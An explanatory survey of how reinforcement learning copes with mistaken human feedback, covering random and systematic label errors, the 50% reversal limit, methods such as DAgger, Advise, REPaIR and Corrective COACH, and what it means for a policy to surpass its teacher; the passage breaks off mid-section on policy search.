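# Learning from mistaken human feedback: how much error reinforcement learning tolerates, and whether a policy can surpass its teacher

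## What feedback errors are, and what it means to surpass a teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Usually the environment supplies a numerical score, such as the points in a video game, and the program adjusts its behaviour to increase it. For many tasks, such as cooking a meal or driving considerately, nobody can write down a suitable score. A person can then replace or add to the score by approving or disapproving of what the program does, correcting it, taking over the controls, or picking the better of two attempts.

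People make mistakes when they give feedback. They press the wrong key, react late, misread what is in front of them, or misunderstand the task. So it matters how much error a learner can absorb before the feedback stops helping. It also matters whether the finished program can become better at the task than its teacher, which depends heavily on what "better" means.

### The learning loop

At each step the learner receives a description of its situation, the state s, and chooses an action a. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, nowadays usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and may return a reward. A task reward is a score that measures success at the task and comes from the environment, not from a teacher. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the loop with the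 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the player's moves, and the task reward is the game score. Points come so rarely in this game that a beginner learns very little from them, which is one reason to want a teacher.

An action can look good now and turn out badly ten steps later. Many algorithms therefore estimate a value function, Q(s,a), which is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Distant rewards usually count for less in this total than near ones. If the learner has accurate values for the best possible policy, it can choose well by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

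Teachers can enter this loop in several ways. Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the learner did, such as "good" or "bad". Corrective feedback specifies what the learner should have done instead, either as a direction of change ("more to the left") or as a specific action. In an intervention, the teacher takes control for a while or stops the learner. A preference label marks the better of two behaviours, and a demonstration is the teacher's own performance of the task, recorded state by state. These forms require different skills. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, point out that an expert may be able to give near-optimal demonstrations when a novice cannot, but that the novice may still evaluate the task competently with the right interface.

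### Imitation and its tie to the teacher

The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the teacher's action from the state, as one would train a program to label photographs. When the policy runs by itself, a small mistake can take it into a state that the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow and further mistakes become more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the teacher's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, compared with an average of one if mistakes were independent.

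Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher demonstrates the task, and a first policy trains on the demonstrations. This policy then runs, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. A new policy trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. After some rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

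DAgger requires a human teacher to supply actions without being fully in control, as if turning a steering wheel that responds only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people perceive this as lag in the machine and change their behaviour to compensate, which makes the labels worse. In their variant, Human-Gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe, takes over, and steers back to safety. The method records the human's actions only during these takeovers. In tests with a car weaving between simulated parked vehicles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few test drives for the results to be statistically meaningful. In simulation,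 they also saw DAgger become unstable in later rounds, when the human had less control, and suspected that the labels were deteriorating. If they are right, a teacher's error rate depends on the interface as well as the person.

Neither method contains anything that would push the policy past its teacher. Training penalises disagreement with the teacher's actions, so a policy that corrects a habitual mistake of the teacher scores worse than one that repeats it. The guarantee for DAgger has the same shape. With J for the total cost of performing the task, π for the learned policy and π* for the teacher's, Ross and colleagues prove that

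J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the disagreement that remains after training and u is the most that a single departure from the teacher's choice can add to the cost. Drive the disagreement to zero and the teacher's own cost is still there. The inequality runs in one direction only, so it does not forbid a better policy, and an imitator that smooths over a teacher's occasional slips may well do a little better than the teacher. Habitual mistakes it will copy.

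### Kinds of error

The simplest error is a reversed signal: "bad" for "good", or a push to the left when the machine should go right. Another is random replacement, where the signal is drawn at random from all possible signals, including the correct one. Published error rates mix the two, but they are not interchangeable. A random choice between "good" and "bad" is right half the time, so replacing 40% of such signals makes only 20% of them wrong. With ten possible actions to recommend, replacing 40% makes 36% wrong. However, a random recommendation may be close to the right one, while a reversed push never is.

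Delay causes another kind of error. A person needs time to see and react, and by then the robot is doing something else. If the robot takes ten actions a second and the teacher takes half a second to respond, each signal arrives five actions late. The learner has to assign the signal to some stretch of past behaviour, and the system's designers often fix the length of that stretch in advance. A late signal does no harm while the behaviour stays uniformly good or uniformly bad. It misleads the learner when the behaviour changes from one to the other, so the errors cluster at the transitions the learner needs to get right.

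Omission, where the teacher gives no feedback, deprives the learner of information but doesn't mislead it, unless the algorithm treats missing feedback as approval. Omission can even help. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preference labels, included simulated teachers, which are programs that give feedback in a person's place so that the experimenter can set the errors exactly. On a difficult task with a four-legged walker, learners did better with a teacher that skipped comparisons between two poor attempts than with one that judged every comparison correctly.

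All of these errors can be random, meaning independent of the situation and of what the learner does, or systematic, meaning they recur in the same situations or for the same kind of behaviour. A driving instructor who occasionally dozes off for a second makes random errors, while one who believes that braking in a bend is good practice makes systematic ones. More feedback helps a learner with the first instructor, but it makes a learner with the second more certain that braking in a bend is right.

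### The arithmetic of random reversal

Suppose a teacher signals +1 for good behaviour and −1 for bad, and each signal arrives reversed with probability p, whatever the situation. When the right signal is +1, the average of what arrives is

(1 − p) × (+1) + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

When the right signal is −1 and the teacher reverses it with probability p, the average signal is −(1 − 2p). Below p = 50%, errors shrink the average but don't change its sign. The factor 1 − 2p equals the teacher's discrimination J, the rate at which the teacher rewards correct behaviour minus the rate at which the teacher rewards incorrect behaviour. At p = 50% the average is zero, and above 50% it has the wrong sign. A teacher who reversed every signal would still be perfectly informative to anyone who knew about the reversal.

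Dividing each signal by 1 − 2p restores the original scale, but it magnifies the random scatter by the same factor. Because the scatter of an average falls only with the square root of the number of signals, matching the precision of error-free feedback takes about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many signals. This approximation is most accurate when even error-free feedback would be split almost evenly between approval and disapproval.

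The other obvious defence is to ask for each label several times and take the majority. With five labels, the majority is right when at least three are correct. At an error rate of 20%, the chance of exactly three correct labels is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%, of four 41.0%, and of five 32.8%, for a total of 94%. At an error rate of 40%, the total is 68%, little better than the 60% of a single label, and reaching 94% takes about sixty labels.

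| Share of signals reversed | Average signal that remains | Feedback needed for equal precision | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 99% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 94% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 84% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 68% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 59% |

The amount of feedback needed rises much faster than the error rate. Compared with error-free feedback, learning takes less than three times as much feedback when 20% of it is wrong, 25 times as much at 40%, and 100 times as much at 45%.

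Theory for reinforcement learning agrees with this sketch. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied the same division to rewards that are reversed at a fixed rate p. At 40% reversal, each observed +1 counts as +5 and each −1 as −5. They proved that Q-learning, a method that estimates Q(s,a) from experience, still converges to the best policy, and that the extra experience it needs grows no faster than 1/(1 − 2p)². The correction requires knowing or estimating p.

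Random reversal is benign because it preserves the expected ranking of all candidates, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. A learner can therefore choose the candidate that fits the faulty labels best, provided it has enough of them. This is easiest to see in classification, the task of sorting examples into two groups. If labels are reversed at rate p, a classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with a share p + (1 − 2p)R of them. With p = 20%, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that is wrong 30% of the time disagrees with 38%. The gap narrows from 20 points to 12, but the better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels.

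All of this assumes that p is the same everywhere. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, and error-free feedback averages +0.8 for route A and +0.4 for route B. If the teacher reverses 30% of the signals on A, perhaps because the camera there is bad, and none on B, the averages become +0.32 and +0.40. Route B now ranks above route A, and no amount of further feedback will correct this. Repeated labels do not help either if they come from people who share a misconception, because those people will make the same mistake.

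### Simulated errors and real ones

The pattern of errors can matter even when the error rate is fixed. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) used a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, as the teacher for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The model compared pairs of images and chose wrongly in 45.8% of cases. The policy trained on these labels scored −201 (closer to zero is better), even though the arithmetic above implies that labels with so many errors are close to worthless. When the same share of labels was reversed at random, the score was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

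Random reversals can also do less harm than other errors, so an error rate is of little use without a description of the errors. A larger model from the same family erred in only 7% of cases, but the policy trained on its feedback scored −158, compared with −22 under random reversal, though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each. In a simulated running task with 40% of labels reversed, the average final score was 309 when the reversals were random and 2 when they fell on the comparisons where the learner's reward estimate was least certain.

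Most research nonetheless assumes one particular pattern. The usual model of a human teacher is "noisily rational", also called Boltzmann-rational. It gives the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B as

e^(βR(A)) / (e^(βR(A)) + e^(βR(B))),

where R is the true worth of each behaviour and β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher tosses a coin, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfection. When the difference in worth times β is 1, this teacher picks the wrong one 27% of the time; when it is 3, only 5%. Mistakes are independent of one another and fall mostly on close calls. It is hard to think of a more convenient way to be wrong.

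Lindner and El-Assady object that real feedback varies with what the teacher knows, with the setting (a doctor may check a machine's output more carefully than someone chatting with a phone assistant), and with time, as teachers tire or learn how the system reacts. B-Pref goes somewhat beyond the standard model. Besides the teacher that skips questions, it includes one that reverses 10% of its answers at random, one that gives most weight to the end of a clip, and one that declares near-ties equal. But Lindner and El-Assady note that none of these is based on data from real people, and Lee and colleagues concede that each may not match human behaviour exactly.

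There is some direct evidence that feedback depends on the learner. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people short videos of a robot arm preparing a salad, some of which included mistakes ranging from missing a cup to putting dishwasher pods in the bowl. After a mistake, people spent longer on their feedback and tied it to a more specific stretch of the video. Given the choice, they tended to instruct a robot that had failed and to evaluate one that had succeeded. Participants responded to recordings, not to a robot that learned from their feedback, so the study did not measure how feedback changes over weeks of training. It does show that a model in which feedback is wrong with a fixed probability is incomplete.

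Whether the omission is serious depends on the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control, and had a program infer what they wanted from their behaviour. When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it had the right model of the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. For example, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not he likes speed, while a short-sighted driver reveals his preference by starting to overtake.

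A later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), is more reassuring about small errors in the human model. It proves that even a tiny error can, in principle, ruin the inferred reward completely, but the proof requires a person whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition (roughly, that raising the worth of an option never makes a person like it less), the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Some simple cases in the paper violate this condition, so it is an assumption to check. Both papers study demonstrations, so their results may not carry over to approvals or preference labels.

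### Three yardsticks for surpassing a teacher

The most natural way to judge whether a policy has surpassed its teacher is to have the teacher perform the same task and compare their rewards. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful advice. Recognising a good jump is easier than making one. A learner with faster reactions or steadier hands than its teacher can use ordinary advice to perform better than the teacher ever could.

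A stricter standard is how well a policy would perform if it did whatever the teacher's signals, taken together, favour in each situation. A policy that learns from labels with 20% random reversals can be right far more than 80% of the time, as the majority vote shows. It is then more accurate than any single label, but it has only recovered what the feedback favoured on balance. To exceed this standard, a policy must depart from the feedback and be right to do so. It needs some other source of information about where to depart, such as a task reward or a built-in assumption about how the teacher errs.

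The remaining yardstick is the teacher's ability to judge results, which can exceed the teacher's ability to produce them. A coach who cannot jump two metres can still see whether a jumper cleared the bar. Once the teacher can no longer tell a policy's better results from its worse ones, only an outside standard can show that the policy is still improving. Go has such a standard because its rules determine who won. Zhang and colleagues cite a program that learned Go from scratch by playing itself and outperformed an earlier one that had started by imitating expert human players.

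An athlete who follows the coach's instructions exactly, under the coach's supervision, and jumps higher than the coach has surpassed the coach's own performance but not the other two yardsticks. The order of difficulty among the yardsticks also varies. A teacher who drives well but explains badly gives feedback that describes worse driving than their own, so a policy could improve on the feedback and still drive worse than the teacher.

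## Approval and disapproval with wrong labels: policy shaping and its successors

A teacher who watches a learner act can label each step "right" or "wrong". Early methods converted these labels into points and added them to the task reward. But it is unclear how many points a "right" should be worth, and a learner can collect points without making progress on the task. In one test, a Pac-Man agent trained this way moved back and forth between two adjacent squares until a ghost came along. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed treating each label as evidence about which action is best and leaving the task reward unchanged.

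Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that each label reaches the learner intact with probability C, independently of all the others. C is therefore one minus the rate of random reversal. For every action in every state, Advise keeps the surplus d, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is good is then

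C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A good action gets a "right" label C/(1 − C) times as often as a bad one, so each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by that factor, and each "wrong" divides them by it. At C = 0.8 the factor is 4, and a surplus of three "right" labels over "wrong" ones gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. At C = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, and the same surplus gives 77%. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, and the probability stays at 50% however many labels arrive. Only the surplus matters, so three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones count the same as 53 "right" and 50 "wrong".

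When the teacher is less reliable, the learner needs a larger surplus and builds it up more slowly. A good action gains an average surplus of 2C − 1 per label. At C = 0.8, the learner needs about five labels on the same action in the same state to reach 98%. At C = 0.6 it needs about fifty, and at C = 0.55 about two hundred.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has a single best action, so a "wrong" label on one action makes each of the others more likely to be the best. If there are four possible actions and only one has been labeled, a surplus of three "right" labels gives that action a 96% probability of being the best at C = 0.8, but only 53% at C = 0.6.

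### Combining labels with experience

The learner also uses the task reward, through Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q(s,a) and uses it to compute the probability that each action is the best. For each action, Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the products to add up to one.

Suppose the learner can go left or right, its own experience gives right a probability of 70%, and the teacher has approved of left three more times than they have disapproved. If each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, the combined probability of left is 96%; at C = 0.6, it is 59%. If experience had given right 99%, left would get only 39% even at C = 0.8. The more certain source prevails, so nobody has to decide in advance when the learner should stop relying on the teacher. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities is correct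 only if their errors are independent.

The designer has to supply C. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the designer assumes 95%, the learner takes a surplus of three approvals as near certainty that an action is good, when the true probability is 77%. More labels can correct this, because a good action's surplus grows in the long run, but a learner that is already certain may stop trying the alternatives. Assuming a C below 50% is worse, because the learner then treats a reliable teacher's approval as evidence against an action.

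Griffith and colleagues tried three assumed values of C with a teacher whose true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless. Learning was faster when they assumed 1.0 than when they assumed the correct value, at least in their two games. They warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommend the closest overestimate the designer can find.

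The games were Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road, on a 4 × 4 grid. A person marked the best action in every state, and a simulated teacher gave labels based on these marks, reversing a fixed share of them at random. For comparison, Griffith and colleagues ran the same learner without a teacher and with three older methods that convert labels into points.

When the teacher labelled half of the actions and reversed 20% of the labels, Advise helped in both games, although one of the older methods did better in Pac-Man. When the teacher labelled every action but reversed 45% of the labels, Advise scored −0.01 in Pac-Man and 0.02 in Frogger, where zero means performing as well as a learner without a teacher. With perfect feedback it had scored 0.77 and 0.45. At 45%, the older methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87 in Pac-Man, which is worse than learning without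 a teacher. Advise avoided that harm but gained nothing useful from the labels within the test's 300 episodes.

The comparison favours Advise because Advise was given the true value of C, while the older methods kept settings tuned on perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues therefore varied the number of points used by one of the older methods. In Pac-Man, a large number worked when 20% of labels were reversed, but when 45% were reversed the best number was zero, which means ignoring the teacher. Tuning a method that uses points therefore also requires knowing the error rate, though less explicitly.

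The teacher's labels were based on an answer key that contained the best action in every state, so no policy could play better than this teacher. The learner could only become more accurate than the individual labels. The same limit applies to most experiments with simulated teachers, because their labels come from a policy that already solves the task.

### Why 50% is the limit, and for what

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how learning slows as the share of reversed labels rises. Their simulated learners either sorted objects or navigated a maze, and a simulated teacher judged every action. Some learners also saw gestures, such as pointing left, and had to work out which action each one stood for. The gestures were always correct in this test. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of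 1,000 training sessions had converged, meaning the learner met a fixed standard for completing the task.

| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, labels only | 503 | 892 | 4,065 | no convergence |
| Maze, labels only | 393 | 871 | 5,681 | no convergence |
| Sorting, labels and gestures | 103 | 142 | 643 | no convergence |
| Maze, labels and gestures | 39 | 47 | 135 | 997 of 1,000 sessions failed |

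When 50% of the labels are wrong, the factor 1 − 2p is zero. Good and bad actions then receive approval equally often, so no algorithm can distinguish them using the labels alone.

Learning is possible below the limit but can still be slow. At a 30% error rate, well below the limit, learning from labels alone took 8 times as many steps as with perfect labels in the sorting task and 14 times as many in the maze. The 1 − 2p arithmetic implies a factor of about 6. Part of the difference is probably because these are the slowest sessions, and because a wrong label also leads the learner to practise the wrong thing.

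With gestures, the maze learner needed fewer steps at 30% error than the learner with perfect labels and no gestures. Every state in which the teacher points left adds evidence about what pointing left means, so the errors average out over many states instead of within each one.

More surprisingly, adding a task reward did not help when half the labels were wrong. Without any teacher, the maze learner converged within about 25,000 steps. With the same task reward and a teacher who labeled at random, it did not converge. Najar and colleagues let each label shift the policy directly by one point, up or down, at every step, whereas an ordinary step in the maze earned a task reward of only −0.01, so the random labels overwhelmed the task reward. In Advise, the same labels at C = 0.5 would have had no effect. Whether a second source of information protects the learner therefore depends on how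 the algorithm weighs it against the labels.

The figure of 50% also applies only to reversals that are equally likely for good and bad actions. Suppose a generous teacher approves 95% of good actions and 70% of bad ones. A beginner that gets nine steps out of ten wrong will receive wrong labels 63.5% of the time. But good actions still earn approval more often than bad ones, giving a discrimination J of 0.25, so a learner that compares actions can find the better one. In general, J has to stay above zero in every state where the learner needs the teacher's help.

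### Judging the teacher by the task reward

With two possible actions, labels alone do not reveal whether a teacher is correct more or less than half the time. A teacher who wants the robot to go left and is correct 70% of the time produces the same labels as one who wants it to go right and is incorrect 70% of the time. Advise resolves this ambiguity with the value the designer chooses for C.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, use the task reward, which they require to be correct. Their algorithm, REPaIR, estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each action in each state. It works as a filter in front of another algorithm, such as Policy Shaping:

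1. During an episode, REPaIR records every state, action and label.
2. At the end, it adds up the task reward for the whole episode. For each recorded action, it remembers the highest total of any episode that included it.
3. It places this total on a scale from 0, the lowest on record, to 1, the highest. The result is the trust in a "good" label for that action. The trust in a "bad" label is one minus the result.
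4. It keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust, and discards the rest.

If the lowest total is −100 and the highest is 90, an action whose best episode earned 85 scores 185/190, or 0.97. A "good" label for that action has a trust of 0.97, and a "bad" label has a trust of 0.03. With the thresholds chosen for Policy Shaping (reverse at 0.05 or below, keep at 0.35 or above), REPaIR keeps the "good" label and reverses the "bad" one. REPaIR may reverse an accurate "bad" label because it credits every action in a successful episode with the episode's total, even a detour that the learner later made up for. It also has little evidence for judging labels until the learner has succeeded at least once.

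Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested a different kind of error from those in the earlier experiments. The learner had to place four objects in one bin and two in another. They randomly chose a share of the states to receive incorrect labels, and the rest received correct ones. They varied this share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Such errors are systematic, so more labels in a state with incorrect labels only make Advise more certain of the wrong action.

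They compared Policy Shaping plus REPaIR, with C fixed at 0.8, to Policy Shaping alone at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99. With 60% of the states mislabelled, the combination did significantly better than all ten. With 20% or 40% mislabelled, it beat half of them and lost to two or three. A designer who knows how good the teacher is can therefore still do better with Policy Shaping alone and a well-chosen C. When the labels were perfect, adding REPaIR to two other feedback methods made them worse at half or more of their settings.

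At a 60% error rate, REPaIR beat all ten values but did not significantly beat a learner without a teacher. It significantly outperformed that learner only when at most 40% of the states were mislabelled. At 40%, a policy that always followed the labels would choose badly in two states out of five. To benefit from such a teacher, the learner had to overrule some of the labels correctly, which is the stricter standard for surpassing a teacher. It could do this because it had a correct task reward. However, the study measured the reward earned during learning and did not compare the final policy with one that obeyed the labels.

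Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to grasp a cup, with a camera system as the teacher. The system approved when the gripper moved closer to the cup, but in a quarter of the positions the gripper completely blocked the camera's view. REPaIR scored 1,788 over 40 episodes, compared with 1,680 for Policy Shaping at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

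### Filtering labels without a task reward

Many uses of human feedback lack a correct task reward. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) presents a method that does not use one during training. The method starts with a few dozen labels known to be correct and a known value for the share of later labels that the teacher will reverse.

The correct labels train a classifier, a small neural network that predicts whether the teacher would approve of an action in a given state. As new labels arrive, the method compares each one with the classifier's prediction. If the known error rate is 30%, it keeps the 70% of labels that best match the predictions. It reverses some of those that match least, because when there are only two labels, the opposite of a wrong one must be right. The kept and reversed labels then train both the policy and the classifier. The approach relies on the fact that neural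 networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Li and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, fetching a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. A simulated teacher labeled each action by comparing it with that of a trained expert policy, and reversed some labels at random. They focused on error rates of 30% and 40%. They used Deep COACH for comparison, which raises the probability of approved actions, lowers that of disapproved ones, and treats every label as correct.

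With a limited number of labels, Deep COACH deteriorated badly in the pole and spacecraft tasks and even lost what it had learned. CANDERE-COACH did well with 30% error in all three tasks. At 40% it still had the best results, but learning to balance the pole became unstable, and the spacecraft's average score ended below the 200 points that count as a successful landing. The paper's claim that the method handles up to 40% error therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

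When Li and colleagues removed the limit on labels, Deep COACH learned to balance the pole even with 40% of them reversed, though slowly. The filter therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but learning is possible without it. The filter also depends on its initial set of labels. In one test of the pole task at 30% error, a classifier trained on 25 correct labels and not retrained passed on labels that were about 70% correct, no better than the raw feedback. Retraining it as the policy explored new states raised this to about 95%. When the initial labels also contained errors, the method still worked at 10% and 20% error but began to fail at 30%.

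The error rate may be harder to know. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, proposes a way to estimate it from the labels. Li and colleagues list situation-dependent errors and a study with human teachers as future work.

### Praise that depends on the learner

These simulated teachers all judge an action the same way throughout training, but people's judgments change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step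 on a scale from −50 to 50.

The first step of that last round was identical for all the dogs. It earned a median of +24 if the dog had been bad before, −23.5 if it had been alright, and −18 if it had been good. The step was better than the bad dog's earlier behavior but worse than the good dog's.

This behaviour differs from random reversal because the early praise is correct when given: the step really was better than what the dog had been doing. The early praise also does not average out. If a mediocre action collects five "right" labels while the learner is a beginner, Advise at C = 0.8 assigns a 99.9% probability that the action is good. Five "wrong" labels from the teacher, who is now more demanding, only bring that probability back to 50%. CANDERE-COACH could fail differently, since a classifier trained on early labels would predict praise where the teacher now criticises, and might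 reverse the criticism.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the total reward the learner can expect from state s if it carries on as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. For a learner that almost always chooses the first, V is about 0 and the second action has an advantage of +5. Once the learner almost always chooses the third, V is about 10 and the second action has an advantage of −5. The third action's own advantage has meanwhile shrunk to almost nothing, which would explain why trainers praise less as a learner improves, although they may also just be tired.

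Their algorithm, Actor-critic COACH (unrelated to Corrective COACH, which learns from corrections), uses each signal to change the current policy instead of adding it to a permanent record. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This guarantee allows for a teacher whose standards change, but not for one who misjudges the advantage in the same way every time.

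A robot experiment shows that misreading correct feedback can do the same damage as wrong feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues used an older method, TAMER, which learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action. They trained a small wheeled robot with many rapid rewards to stay still in front of a ball. Later they gave it a single reward for staying still. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell, and the robot drove forward. In Actor-critic COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following the ball, in less than two minutes each. This trainer was an expert who knew the algorithm, so the result is weaker evidence about how well the public could train the robot.

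### Brain signals as feedback

A more recent experiment returns to adding points to the task reward, with a teacher who does not have to say anything. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the electrical response that appears in a person's brain when they notice a mistake. A decoder, a neural network that reads recordings from the scalp, estimates the probability q that the person saw an error. The learner then receives

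task reward + α × (0.5 − q),

so that a probable error costs points and α sets the weight of the brain signal. The learner was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to move an object past obstacles. Its task reward covered only success and collisions.

| Weight α | 0 (no brain signal) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

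A moderate weight of 0.3 worked best. At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but did worse than without any brain signal. Kim and colleagues suspect that strong but unreliable criticism made it too cautious to finish the task. This fits the Pac-Man result, where the right number of points depended on the teacher's error rate, so a weight of 0.3 may suit only this decoder.

The spread around the average of 0.37 was 0.45, almost as wide as if every attempt had either succeeded or failed, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences. A second test, at a weight of 0.3, provides better evidence. It used separate decoders for twelve people, with five runs for each person. For nearly all of them, the arm learned faster with the signal than without it, including for some whose decoders were only moderately accurate.

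However, none of the twelve people watched this arm. The signals came from a public set of recordings of people observing another robot, and Kim and colleagues write only that they streamed the recorded segments in sequence. It remains unclear how a recording could be used to judge a movement that the person never saw.

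## Corrections with reversed advice: Corrective COACH and policy search

Approval and disapproval are less useful when an action is a quantity. For example, a motor can push a cart with any force between two limits, and a teacher who disapproves of one force gives no hint about which other force to try. With corrective feedback, the teacher says "more" or "less", so the learner knows whether to increase or decrease the force, but not by how much. A reversed correction makes the learner change the force in the wrong direction. Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar and Kober (2018), in *A fast hybrid reinforcement learning framework with human corrective feedback*, measured how much harm reversed corrections do and how much of that harm a score from the environment can undo.

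They built on Corrective COACH, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, which uses no task reward.

### From key press to new action

The learner keeps two functions of the state s. P(s) is the policy and gives the action, such as a force. H(s) predicts the teacher's advice on a scale from −1 for "less" to +1 for "more". Both are weighted sums of the same features. In the cart task there are 256 of these, each responding to one region of possible positions and speeds, so a correction in one state also changes the action in similar states. Learning goes as follows:

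1. The learner observes the state and carries out the action P(s).
2. The teacher presses a key if the action should have been larger (h = +1) or smaller (h = −1). If the teacher presses nothing, nothing changes.
3. The learner moves H(s) towards h by a fraction β of the difference between them. Celemin and colleagues set β to 0.3.
4. The learner changes the action by |H(s)| × e × h. The designer fixes the size e in advance. Celemin and colleagues started from half the range of possible actions and tuned it for each task.

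When the learner acts too fast for a person to judge each step, it spreads each feedback signal over several recent steps, according to how long people usually take to react.

H(s) affects only the size of a change, and the teacher's signal sets the direction. Suppose e is 1, H starts at zero, and a single feature describes the state. Three "more" signals in a row raise H to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, and the action rises by those amounts in turn. If the teacher then signals "less", H drops to 0.16 and the action falls by only 0.16. The idea is that a teacher who repeats the same advice wants a large change, while one who alternates is fine-tuning. As a side effect, one mistaken signal among several consistent ones does little damage.

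### Why contradictory advice shrinks the steps

Now suppose the right advice in some state is always "more", and the teacher reverses a share p of the signals. The signals average 1 − 2p. If H has settled at this average, each correct signal moves the action by (1 − 2p)e in the right direction, and each reversed signal moves it equally far in the wrong one. The expected movement per signal is therefore

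(1 − 2p) × (1 − 2p)e = (1 − 2p)²e.

With the adjustment, the expected movement is 0.36e at 20% error and 0.04e at 40%. With steps of a fixed size e, it would be 0.2e at 40% error, so the adjustment makes learning five times slower at that rate. But each wrong signal also moves the policy only a fifth as far, so the policy varies less around the right action.

In practice the steps are larger than the formula implies. With β at 0.3, H depends mostly on the last few signals, so it keeps fluctuating. At 40% error, H averages 0.2 but is often negative, and the step size depends only on its magnitude. In the single-feature example, that magnitude averages nearly 0.4.

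The learner cannot distinguish a teacher who is fine-tuning from one who is making mistakes, because both produce alternating signals. H also measures only whether the teacher is consistent. Random errors slow learning, but a teacher who always says "more" when "less" would be right drives H to 1, and the learner then takes the largest steps the method allows in the wrong direction.

### Adding a cost function

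Celemin and colleagues combined the corrections with policy search, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy's weights directly, without estimating the value of individual actions. In each round of ten episodes, the learner tries a different random variation of the current weights in each episode and adds up the cost, which is the negative of the task reward. It then rescales the ten costs from 0 for the best episode to 1 for the worst and averages the ten sets of weights, counting each in proportion to e^(−R/λ), where R is its rescaled cost. If λ is 0.2, the worst episode counts for less than 1% as much as the best.

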